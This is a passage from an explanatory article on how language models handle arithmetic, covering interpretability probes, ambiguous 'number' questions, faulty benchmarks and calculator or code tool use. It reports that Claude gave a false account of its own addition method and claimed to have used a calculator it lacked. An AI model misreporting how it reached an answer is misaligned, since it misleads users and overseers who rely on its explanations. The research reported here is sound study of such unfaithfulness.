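so that 9 sits next to 0, as on a dial with ten marks. On numbers kept out of the training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. A probe that looked for the whole number on a single dial succeeded less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama, which gives every number up to 999 its own token. It must have learned that 375 consists of 3, 7 and 5, just as it had to learn the letters of "berry".

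Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these dials by turning one of them halfway round, which adds 5 to the digit, while the model worked on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Turning the tens dial should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time. The dials clearly affect the answer, but the modest success rate suggests that the network also holds the number in other forms.

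*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), examines what the network does with the digits. They ran a calculation such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component with its activity during a different calculation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

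Most of these neurons each respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. If a second neuron raised the probability of numbers ending in 8, the two together would make 158, 168 and 178 the most likely answers to 226 − 68, and further rules could then single out 158. No single neuron does the subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

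They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the calculations that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some answers were still correct because other rules also supported them. When the unaltered model made an error, plenty of rules still applied, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. A system like this can get a wide range of calculations right and still fail on an ordinary one, as GPT-5.2 did on 127 × 82, though nobody has published a trace of that error.

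Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons whether a calculation appears in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The result is strong evidence that the models use some of the same mechanisms across formats, but weaker evidence that the failed runs needed only a small correction, because the copied activity came from a run that had already worked out the answer.

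Some researchers see more of a general method in these networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that an addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, which represents numbers on several circles at once, implements a general and reliable algorithm, at least for as long as the model keeps using it. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a rule such as "the result ends in 8" can be one part of a circular representation. But Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers small enough to fit in one token, and reliability at that size is little evidence of reliability on 50-digit sums, where every model that Bie and colleagues tested without tools made errors.

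Training data probably influences what kind of method a network develops. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares a model trained on nine-digit addition with one trained on three-digit addition. A probe could read the last digit of a number token from a circular pattern 84% of the time in the nine-digit model, but only 11% of the time, which is close to chance, in the three-digit model. Three-digit sums may be few enough that a network can learn to do them without that structure.

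### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at the same time, rather than looking the answer up in a memorised table of two-digit sums or following the schoolbook procedure.

The technical account on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, describes two paths the model uses to add 36 and 59. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, applying a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

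The model can thus get the tens digit right without carrying. The method works as long as the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. With a worse estimate, the model would pick 85 or 105 instead of 95, an error of exactly 10. Levy and Geva found many errors of that kind in Llama, although they tested sums of more numbers and Llama may not use the same two paths.

The memorised rule for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. It was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and when it predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers swapped in the rule for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the rule to add.

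*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports separate neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B, so Claude is not the only model that handles the two digits separately. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The trace showed no such procedure, only the same two paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

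A model's explanation of a sum is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer, but it can still be useful as a second calculation. A reader can check each line, and if the explanation leads to a different number from the answer, at least one of them is wrong.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is more likely to be its real method, because the answer can depend on it, but the model can also make that reasoning up. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it did use the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace suggested that it was guessing.

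## How does wording such as "the number" mislead models and testers?

"Number" can mean a quantity, a string of digits, a label or a count, and a question about "the number" can have a different correct answer for each meaning. A tester who has only one meaning in mind may mark a reasonable answer wrong. People also excuse plain errors because the question could be stretched to mean something else.

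### Four meanings of "number"

In arithmetic a number is a quantity, and 120 is the same quantity as 0120 or 120.0. A phone number is a string of digits, so adding a zero at the front makes it a different phone number. Version numbers, dates and Bible verses are labels, which put things in order but don't measure anything. A number can also be a count, either of occurrences or of distinct kinds.

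Someone who asks a model to reverse the number 120 could want 021, which reverses the string, or 21, which is the quantity those digits stand for. The number of letters in "banana" is six if every letter counts and three if only different letters do (b, a and n). Python can return any of these:

```python
"120"[::-1]           # "021"
int("120"[::-1])      # 21
len("banana")         # 6
len(set("banana"))    # 3
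```

This code is unambiguous because the programmer chose a meaning when writing it, but whoever answers the English question has to make that choice themselves. Someone asked "How many letters are in the number 17?" must also choose between the digits, which contain no letters, and the word "seventeen", which contains nine.

The word "the" makes it easy to miss that a question may have more than one answer. "The king of Norway" presupposes that Norway has exactly one king, and "the number of letters in banana" presupposes that there is exactly one such number. A reader who accepts this has little reason to check whether there are two. "What is the number between 3 and 5?" sounds definite, but the answer is 4 only if the number has to be whole.

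A model could ask what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to, but rarely ask for clarification. It used 575 ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA dataset, averaging about 4.3 readings each. These were factual questions, not sums, but there is no obvious reason why models would ask more often about sums. Many arithmetic tests also rule out clarifying questions by instructing the model to give only the answer, as Bie and colleagues' addition prompt did.

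### 9.11 and 9.9

The decimal 9.9 is larger than 9.11, because 9.9 is the same as 9.90. But when the numbers are labels, such as software versions or chapter and verse, 9.11 usually comes after 9.9. 16x Eval, which makes a tool for comparing models, argues that a model given no context has to guess which meaning the user wants, and recommends starting the question with "In maths".

Some evidence suggests that the label meaning interferes inside the network. Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for looking inside models, reported in 2024 that removing the neurons associated with Bible verses raised a Llama model's accuracy on comparisons of this kind by 21 percentage points. Given such a large effect, these neurons were probably contributing to the errors. The model may still not have taken the question to be about the Bible, because a network can have many associations active at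 once, and some of them can push it towards 9.11 without forming a coherent interpretation of the question.

In December 2025, Stevens, in *LLM arithmetic*, tried a related question, 3.9 − 3.11. Stevens thought that models got it wrong because they associated the numbers with dates and Bible verses, and predicted that they would do better if the notation was clearly mathematical. Stevens then put the expression between dollar signs, which mark a formula in the typesetting system TeX. Every model Stevens tried got this version right, including ones that failed on the plain version. Stevens concluded that the error is purely a misreading, and therefore terrible evidence that models lack general intelligence.

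The post doesn't list the models tested or give any counts, so the reliability of its result is hard to judge. The misreading is also harder to defend for a subtraction than for a comparison, because people can sensibly ask which of two verses comes later but don't subtract one verse from another.

Numbers in an equation are even harder to mistake for labels. In the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, users reported that the chat version of GPT-5 failed on 5.9 = x + 5.11. One of them added that even the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, at its lowest setting, got it right nearly every time. In one example, the chat version gave the correct answer, 0.79, when instructed to write numbers to the same number of decimal places. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar test with 10.9 = x + 10.11 in Microsoft 365, where the result depended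 on the mode the user selected.

Ni's explanation is based on tokens rather than labels. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens picks 9.11 as the larger number because 11 is more than 9.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the results in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), which asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was wrong every time when the prompt had the form "Q: … A:" and 95% of the time in its normal chat format. It was right every time when the prompt was a plain line ending in "Answer:". Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times but with the randomness turned off, so the repeats add little evidence. The difference between formats is still striking, because "Q:" would not lead a human reader to mistake a decimal for a Bible verse.

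The same model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both the "Q: … A:" and the plain format. Verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7, and 12 is more than 7, so both the label explanation and the token explanation predict an error there. The model also compared 3.4 with 3.25 correctly. Sandoval repaired the 9.8 error by copying part of one layer's activity from a plain-format run into a "Q: … A:" run, but this did not work for 10.9 and 10.11. Labels and tokens probably both contribute to these errors, but neither explains why the model fails on one pair and not on another very similar pair.

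Models also get comparisons wrong when a number is in scientific notation, which nobody uses for labels such as dates or versions. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, and seven smaller models were right between 50% and 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet probes of the smaller models' internal activity could identify the larger number more than 90% of the time.

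Newer models mostly get the famous question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger right. In *Which number is larger?*, a poll of dozens of models by the AI company Opper, 41 of the 48 replies chose 9.9. The seven wrong replies came largely from older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. None mentioned versions, dates or verses. Claude 3 Haiku wrote that 9.11 is greater by 0.21. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900 but then stated that both have a 1 in the tenths place. In another Opper poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, all four models correctly answered no, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Most models gave a single reply, so the polls can't establish error rates.

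According to 16x Eval, newer models get the question right because they treat it as a question about mathematics. This is a sensible default, but it will mislead someone who is asking about software and doesn't say so.

Defining a label explicitly doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can apply the rules that programs use to choose software versions. In Cargo, the package manager for the programming language Rust, ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Models often took it to mean anything above 1.0.0 and wrongly accepted version 1.0.5. Putting the rule in the prompt corrected this.

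### Rupees in "berry"

A commenter on Transluce's launch announcement reported asking a Llama model "How many rs are in berry?" and getting the answer zero. Transluce's tool showed that a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities was active, presumably because the model took "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

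Zero is the right answer to how many rupees there are in a berry, so the explanation is coherent. But it is based on one conversation, and the commenter doesn't mention suppressing an unrelated group of neurons for comparison. The model's answer may have been so unstable that many disturbances would have changed it.

Even if the explanation is right, the question was not ambiguous, because no competent reader would think it was about money. The explanation would mean that the model misread a clear question, which is still an error, but a different one from miscounting. The difference matters to anyone who wants to fix the model or find out whether it can count. A tester can avoid this misreading by writing "the letter r".

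### Calculators disagree too

Some expressions are ambiguous enough that even calculators evaluate them differently. In Texas Instruments' *Calculators, Chaos and the Sheriff of Order*, a mathematics teacher recounts a dream about a saloon quarrel in which two people enter 6/2(2+1) on the company's graphing calculators. The TI-82 gives 1 and the TI-83 gives 9.

| Calculator | How it groups the expression | Result |
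|---|---|---|
| TI-82 | 6 / (2 × 3) | 1 |
| TI-83 and later | (6 / 2) × 3 | 9 |

The TI-82 gives priority to multiplication written without a sign, so that people can enter 1/2X as they would write it on paper. Texas Instruments' *Implied Multiplication Versus Explicit Multiplication on TI Graphing Calculators* confirms that the company dropped this rule for later families. If the user types the multiplication sign, all the calculator models give 9.

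Casio has a rule like the older one. Its *Parentheses Auto Complete* explains that the calculator turns 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) into 6 ÷ (2(1 + 2)), which is 1. But Plus Magazine describes a well-known picture of two Casio calculators showing different answers to this expression.

Plus Magazine traces the dispute to whether a(b) should always be interchangeable with a × b or with (ab). Neither rule follows from the rest of mathematics, so the expression has no definite value without an agreed convention. The *Physical Review* journals tell contributors to multiply before dividing, which gives 1, while schools often teach pupils to work from left to right, which gives 9.

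A tester who marks a model wrong for answering 1 would also have to mark the TI-82 wrong, even though it can divide. Unlike the calculators, a language model can give both answers and explain why they differ.

### Faulty questions in published tests

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with official answers. If an official answer assumes one reading of an ambiguous question, a model that picks the other reading is marked wrong. This matters most when models score close to 100%, because a few faulty questions can then account for most of the remaining errors.

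Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to measure the damage done by faulty questions and answers in fifteen older benchmarks. They gave 3,662 questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed badly written questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

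They removed 662 questions, 352 of them from a single benchmark about photographs. One such question was whether a baby is wearing socks, when the picture doesn't show the baby's feet. They also removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the other fourteen benchmarks, about one in ten, and corrected the official answers to 26 more.

Some of the removed questions were ill-posed rather than ambiguous. They had no correct answer because they contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. One problem starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides the new cows among "the twenty stalls".

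Cleaning changed the error counts by very different amounts, as these averages across the tested models show:

| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (longer school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

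Problems with the questions explained most of the models' errors on SVAMP, about half on GSM8K, and fewer than half on Winograd.

Some of the genuine failures are on very simple problems. In one, a school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and every bus has 6 seats. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738, which is wrong on any reading of the question. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, and the model made this mistake in 20% of them. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the faulty questions are a problem for testing any model.

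The count of bad questions is probably too low, because nobody inspected an ambiguous question if every model happened to read it in the sense that matched the official answer. The program-generated logic benchmarks contained few or no bad questions.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found more ambiguous questions in MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that translators put into ten other languages. Many turn on the meanings of "number" and "how many":

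- Dolly has two books and Pandora has one, and each reads all of them. They read three different books, but there are six readings in total.
- Gene makes one quilt block for each holiday, takes four holidays a year, and has done so from age 23 to 34. That is 44 blocks for eleven years, or 48 if both the first and the last year count.
- Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. Some readers take this to mean two years and others three.

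Apart from one problem that was simply wrong, the quilt question was the one that most models missed.

### Number formats across languages

The bigger problem in MGSM was the scoring. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, so it appeared to be much worse at mathematics in French than in Swahili.

Punctuation was part of the explanation. English uses a comma to separate thousands and a point for decimals, and many other languages do the reverse. The scoring program deleted commas and treated every point as a decimal point. If GPT-5 answered a French question with "2.000", meaning two thousand, the program read it as 2 and marked it wrong. When Peter and colleagues changed only the scoring program, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%. When they also corrected the questions, it rose to 98.4%, compared with 99.6% in English.

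Bengali had a similar problem, because models sometimes answered in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't recognise. Better scoring raised the result of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 86.4% with no change to the model or the questions.

Some of the translations were also wrong. One English problem makes "every second glass" cheaper, but the German version makes every additional glass cheaper, which changes the answer.

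The scores after both corrections are probably slightly too high. Peter and colleagues looked for problems that strong models had failed, retranslated or rephrased them, and checked whether models could now solve them. This removes bad questions, but it may also make some fair, difficult ones easier. The improvement from fixing the scoring program alone isn't affected by this.

The tester was at fault in the MGSM case, but number formats also mislead models. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 336 calculations in six formats and asked for each answer in the same format as the question. The models did best with the format usual in English, such as 922,436.38, and worst when the comma and point swapped roles, as in 922.436,38. The researchers suggest this is because groups of digits separated by points in training text are often IP addresses, the numeric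 addresses of computers on a network, which people don't add up.

Telling the models which symbol was the decimal marker made almost no difference, though it should have helped if they had merely been unsure what the comma meant. Two worked examples improved their performance by 20% to 60%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lay in writing the answer in an unfamiliar format. When they accepted answers in any format, most models did nearly as well with the formatted numbers as with plain ones, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

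### How to tell ambiguity from error

To help decide whether a question's wording caused a wrong answer, a tester can check whether competent readers disagree about what the question means, whether a clarifying phrase changes the model's answer, and whether the original answer fits the model's stated interpretation of the question.

Competent readers can agree quite well on which questions are ambiguous. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two people sorted 80 search queries into clear and ambiguous ones and gave the same label to 76. Both had worked on the paper, so they probably shared some assumptions, and two strangers might agree less often. It also helps if the readers haven't seen the model's answer, because people can easily excuse an answer they have already seen.

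Using other models as the readers may not reveal whether a question is ambiguous. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which studied whether models can judge what an automatic checker can verify, argues that real ambiguity should make models share the same uncertainty. It found that they confidently contradicted one another, and took this as a sign of error. But models could also do this if each settled on one reading of an ambiguous question and missed the other, just as the TI-82 and TI-83 calculators give different answers without flagging any ambiguity. The study's better evidence is that a single model reversed its own judgement when the researchers rephrased a question without changing its meaning.

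When a question is ambiguous because it lacks a necessary detail, adding that detail makes it answerable. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), researchers made questions ambiguous by removing such a detail, and human annotators checked that a clarification such as "Which year do you mean?" would make each one fully answerable. A tester asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger can supply the missing detail by adding "as decimals". If the model still picks 9.11, ambiguity doesn't explain the error.

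If the model changes its answer to 9.9, the result is harder to interpret. Ambiguity may have caused the first answer, but Llama's answer also changed when Sandoval only changed the prompt from the "Q: … A:" format to the plain one. The model's new answer is good evidence of ambiguity only if some human readers also needed the clarification.

The remaining check is to let the model explain its answer. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a reply in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8. The model writes that it is comparing decimal numbers, then that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Since the model says it is reading the numbers as decimals, its answer can't be defended as a comparison of software versions. The check is better at confirming a mistake than at ruling one out, because a model can produce a tidy explanation after the fact, as Claude did when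 it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

By these checks, 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) is ambiguous. Educated readers disagree about it, an extra pair of parentheses settles it, and 1 and 9 each follow from a recognised rule. A test can allow for such questions by accepting every valid reading, as *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does for dates that could be in day-month or month-day order. The bare question about 9.11 and 9.9 is a borderline case, because some people think of version numbers first. But when a wrong answer comes with reasoning, the reasoning nearly always describes the numbers as decimals, so most of these answers are errors.

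Ambiguity is a weak excuse for answering "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The best defence is that someone unsure of the spelling might want to know whether "berry" has one r or two, and "two" would help them. But few people would read a question about the whole word that way. Counting distinct letters rather than occurrences doesn't justify "two" either, because it gives one for any word that contains an r.

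The models' own replies are also evidence against the excuse. In the exchange that went viral in August 2024, ChatGPT reached a total of three before answering two, so it had evidently treated the question as a request to count every r. Doubt about a double letter also can't explain why ChatGPT later found only one r in "cranberry".

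## Which work belongs to the model and which to a program?

The model should read the question and decide what to calculate, and a program should do the calculation. A system that combines the two still makes mistakes, because the model can give the program the wrong instructions, misreport its result or fail to call it at all. How much a tool helps therefore depends on the model using it, and a weak model can do worse with a calculator than without one.

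### A word problem in four steps

A bakery bakes 200 loaves on Monday. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 that it couldn't sell. How many loaves does the bakery have now?

| Step | In this problem | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | Sold loaves leave the bakery and returned loaves come back | Language and some knowledge of shops |
| Write the calculation | 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 | Turning language into exact notation |
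| Run it | 74 | Exact execution |
| Report the result | "The bakery has 74 loaves." | Language and correct copying |

When text-davinci, an early OpenAI model, answered this question directly, it gave 62 because it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct, since 200 − (93 + 39 + 6) is 62, so a calculator given the same expression would have returned the same wrong answer.

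The strawberry question is the opposite case. It is easy to understand and the program is one line long, so nearly all the difficulty is in counting the letters, which a tool can do. The car wash question requires no calculation once a model has worked out that the car must get to the car wash too.

### From program-aided prompting to built-in tools

In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues proposed leaving the calculation to an interpreter, in *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*. Their prompts contained a few solved problems in which each solution was a short Python program. A model that continues this pattern writes a program for the new question, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it. For the bakery question, text-davinci wrote a program equivalent to this:

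```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned   # 74
```

This time the model added the returned loaves. Naming each quantity may have helped, but one example can't show that models generally read more carefully when they write code.

The method also works for instructions that involve no arithmetic. When text-davinci had to repeat "duck" four times and say "quack" halfway through, its direct answer contained two quacks. When it wrote a program instead, its loop correctly inserted one quack after the second duck.

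In program-aided prompting, every question goes to the interpreter, and its output is the answer. The model therefore can't skip the program or miscopy the result. This suits a researcher with a file of word problems, but a chat product also has to write letters and summarise documents, so current systems usually let the model decide when to use a tool.

*Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions two other steps in this development. ReAct, which also first appeared in 2022, has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as tool calls. ReTool, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to make the calls. Built-in code execution is now an ordinary product feature, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro much better at long sums in Bie and colleagues' test.

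According to *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a model bases this decision on the user's question and a list of tools that the application puts into the model's input. The list describes each tool and the inputs it accepts.

### How much tools help

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, measured the effect of different tools separately. Their benchmark generates new problems for 44 tasks, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They tested nine models in five settings: with no tools, with a calculator, with a Python interpreter, with web search, and with all three. GPT-5 had these scores, in per cent:

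| Difficulty | Examples | No tools | Calculator | Code | Web search | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sums, counts, sorting | 88.4 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Medium | Number sequences | 61.6 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Hard | Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi | 50.3 | 58.4 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 71.8 |

Web search hardly helped, as expected if the problems are new. A calculator helped mainly with arithmetic. It raised GPT-5's multiplication score from 82.4% to 98.2%, but its sorting score only from 87.2% to 87.4%. Code execution raised the multiplication score to 97.8% and the sorting score to 96.4%.

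A calculator doesn't get products wrong, so the remaining 1.8% of multiplication errors must have happened in the steps around it. Sudoku shows this more clearly. A short program can solve any ordinary Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking, but the model has to write that program before a Python interpreter can run it. GPT-5 with an interpreter solved only 67.2% of the puzzles, up from 12.3% without tools.

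Much the same team tested tools on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and finding an average. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, were mainly interested in how many tokens models spend on easy questions. They gave twelve models a calculator and two ways of running code. These are five of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Average tokens per answer |
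|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 992 → 1,347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 97.9% | 268 → 567 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 89.7% | 313 → 678 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 83.1% | 379 → 892 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 74.6% | 6,066 → 8,234 |

Tools removed well over half of Llama's errors but less than a tenth of those made by Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model trained to reason at length. Phi-4-reasoning was also less accurate than the ordinary Phi-4 and wrote 16 times as much. When it had to average a list of numbers, for example, it abandoned a correct result while checking its work and gave a wrong answer, an error that a calculator does little to prevent.

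*BeyondBench* reports 97.3% as GPT-5's score on easy tasks with all tools, but the overthinking study reports it as the score without any. Both give the same average answer length, 992 tokens, so this is probably one set of results under two labels. The same contradiction appears in the results for the smaller GPT-5 models and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose 89.4% is reported both ways.

The label "without tools" seems more likely to be right for the GPT-5 models. In *BeyondBench*, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of them, scored 58.3% on easy tasks without tools, 71.8% with code, and 96.2% with code, a calculator and web search together, although the calculator and web search had added very little separately. Elsewhere in the paper, letting GPT-5-nano reason for longer was enough to raise its score from 52% to 96%. Much of the apparent gain from combining the tools therefore probably came from written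 reasoning.

If so, the two studies are reasonably consistent. Code execution adds about seven points to GPT-5's score on easy tasks when it reasons very little, and tools add about two when it reasons at length. This labelling problem doesn't affect the results for Llama and Phi-4, which support the more general conclusion that tools help but don't make every model reliable.

### The errors that remain

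In the overthinking study, Srivastava and colleagues read through failed answers from models with tools and found three main kinds of error:

- **Malformed expression.** The model sends the calculator something incomplete, such as "45 * 67 * 89 *".
- **Wrong tool.** The model asks the calculator to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which needs a program.
- **Wrong algorithm.** The model writes code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as sorting a list from high to low when the question asks for low to high.

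Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters failed mainly because they wrote malformed expressions or used the wrong tools. When the strongest models failed on hard tasks, it was mostly because they wrote the wrong algorithm.

A malformed expression is the easiest of these errors to catch, because the calculator returns an error message and the application can let the model try again. Code that sorts in the wrong direction still returns a list, with no error message. As models improve, more of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that the software can't detect.

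Models also did worse on larger problems, even with tools. Their scores fell by 23 to 37 percentage points when the Tower of Hanoi went from five disks to seven, or when a puzzle about placing queens went from an 8 × 8 board to a 12 × 12 one. This is odd, because a correct program for five disks also works for seven. The models may have written programs that suited only the smaller case, or made mistakes in copying out the solution, which for the Tower of Hanoi grows from 31 moves to 127.

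A model can also get the right result from a tool and then not use it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls this "tool ignored" and looks for it in failed answers to mathematics problems by checking whether the code had returned the correct result. GPT-4o did something similar without a tool when it counted three r's in "strawberry" and then went back to two.

*BeyondBench* puts rates on several of these steps:

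| | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call succeeds | 94.2% | 41.2% |
| Picks the right tool | 89.1% | 34.8% |
| Writes correct code | 91.3% | 37.4% |
| Interprets the result correctly | 88.7% | 32.1% |

These rates must include the hard puzzles, because GPT-5 got 99.4% of plain sums right with a calculator and could not have done so if it misinterpreted one result in nine. Either way, the small model fails more often than it succeeds at every step, so another tool would probably not help it much.

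### How reliable is the combination?

A simple formula shows how these steps combine:

P(correct) = P(read) × [P(call) × P(run and copy) + (1 − P(call)) × P(unaided)]

P(read) is the chance that the model understands the question. P(call) is the chance that it then calls the tool. P(run and copy) is the chance that a call leads to the right result in the answer, so malformed expressions, failed runs and miscopied digits all lower it. P(unaided) is the chance that the model gets the answer right when it doesn't call the tool.

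Suppose these are 0.99, 0.90, 0.995 and 0.80. The values are invented, but they could describe a good model with a calculator. Then:

0.99 × (0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.99 × 0.9755 ≈ 0.966

Out of 1,000 questions, the system gets about 34 wrong:

| What happens | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the question | 10 | 10 |
| It reads correctly and calls the tool | 891 | about 4 |
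| It reads correctly and doesn't call the tool | 99 | about 20 |

More than half of the errors come from the tenth of questions on which the model skips the tool. If it calls the tool every time, its accuracy is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, and errors fall from 34 to 15. Most of those 15 are misreadings, which a perfect calculator can't prevent.

The formula assumes that a misread question always leads to a wrong answer. P(unaided) must be the model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer without the tool. If the model skips the tool only for sums like 2 + 3 and gets 99% of those right, the total is again about 0.985, so skipping does no noticeable harm. Skipping is risky when the model does it for problems like 127 × 82 because the numbers look small.

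The formula also shows that a calculator makes a system worse when P(run and copy) is lower than P(unaided). This was the case for Llama 3.2 3B in *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-style word problems with large numbers. Llama called the calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. If the problems with calculator calls were about as hard as those without, these figures imply that Llama solved roughly 17% without the calculator and under 2% with it.

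### Deciding whether to call

Wu and colleagues divide the decision to use a tool into three parts. Need is whether the model would fail without the tool. Utility is how much the tool changes the model's score, which can be a negative amount. Affordability is whether the improvement is worth the cost. They measured need and utility by running every question once without the tool and once with it, then compared the results with what the model did when it could choose whether to use the tool. They tested seven models with a calculator and with web search.

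The models called tools they didn't need and skipped calls that would have helped. Several called the calculator for nearly every multiplication problem, including ones they could do without it. They also didn't reliably call a tool after saying they needed help, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called one after saying it didn't need help.

The harm from an unnecessary call depends on the tool. The calculator in this study ran locally and cost nothing, so a needless call wasted only a little time and some tokens. Web searches by GPT-5.5 on a set of 500 questions cost $0.94 in one setup and $5.80 in another. A search can also make an answer worse by bringing in misleading text. In one test of GPT-OSS-120B, about a third of the answers that had been good without a search got worse with one.

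A capable model should nearly always call a tool for a question that a simple program can answer. The call takes little compute and gives an exact result, and in tests on plain multiplication, a successful call rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. Limiting calls makes more sense for web searches, or for small models that can't use a calculator properly.

Prompts alone don't seem to be a good way to control whether a model calls a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that models told to call tools less often lost a lot of accuracy on hard tasks for each call saved. It instead uses a probe that predicts, just before the answer begins, whether the model needs the tool. The software then starts the model's reply with a sentence that fits the prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool".

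Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers, which usually predicted whether a model needed a tool better than the model's own statements did. The benefits on GSM-Hard were modest. With the classifier, Google's Gemma 3 27B used the calculator on 29% of problems instead of 94%, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 59%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, because the classifier made it use the calculator more often and its answers were worse when it did. It is evidently easier to predict that a model will fail alone than that it will succeed with a tool.

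### Training a model to use a calculator

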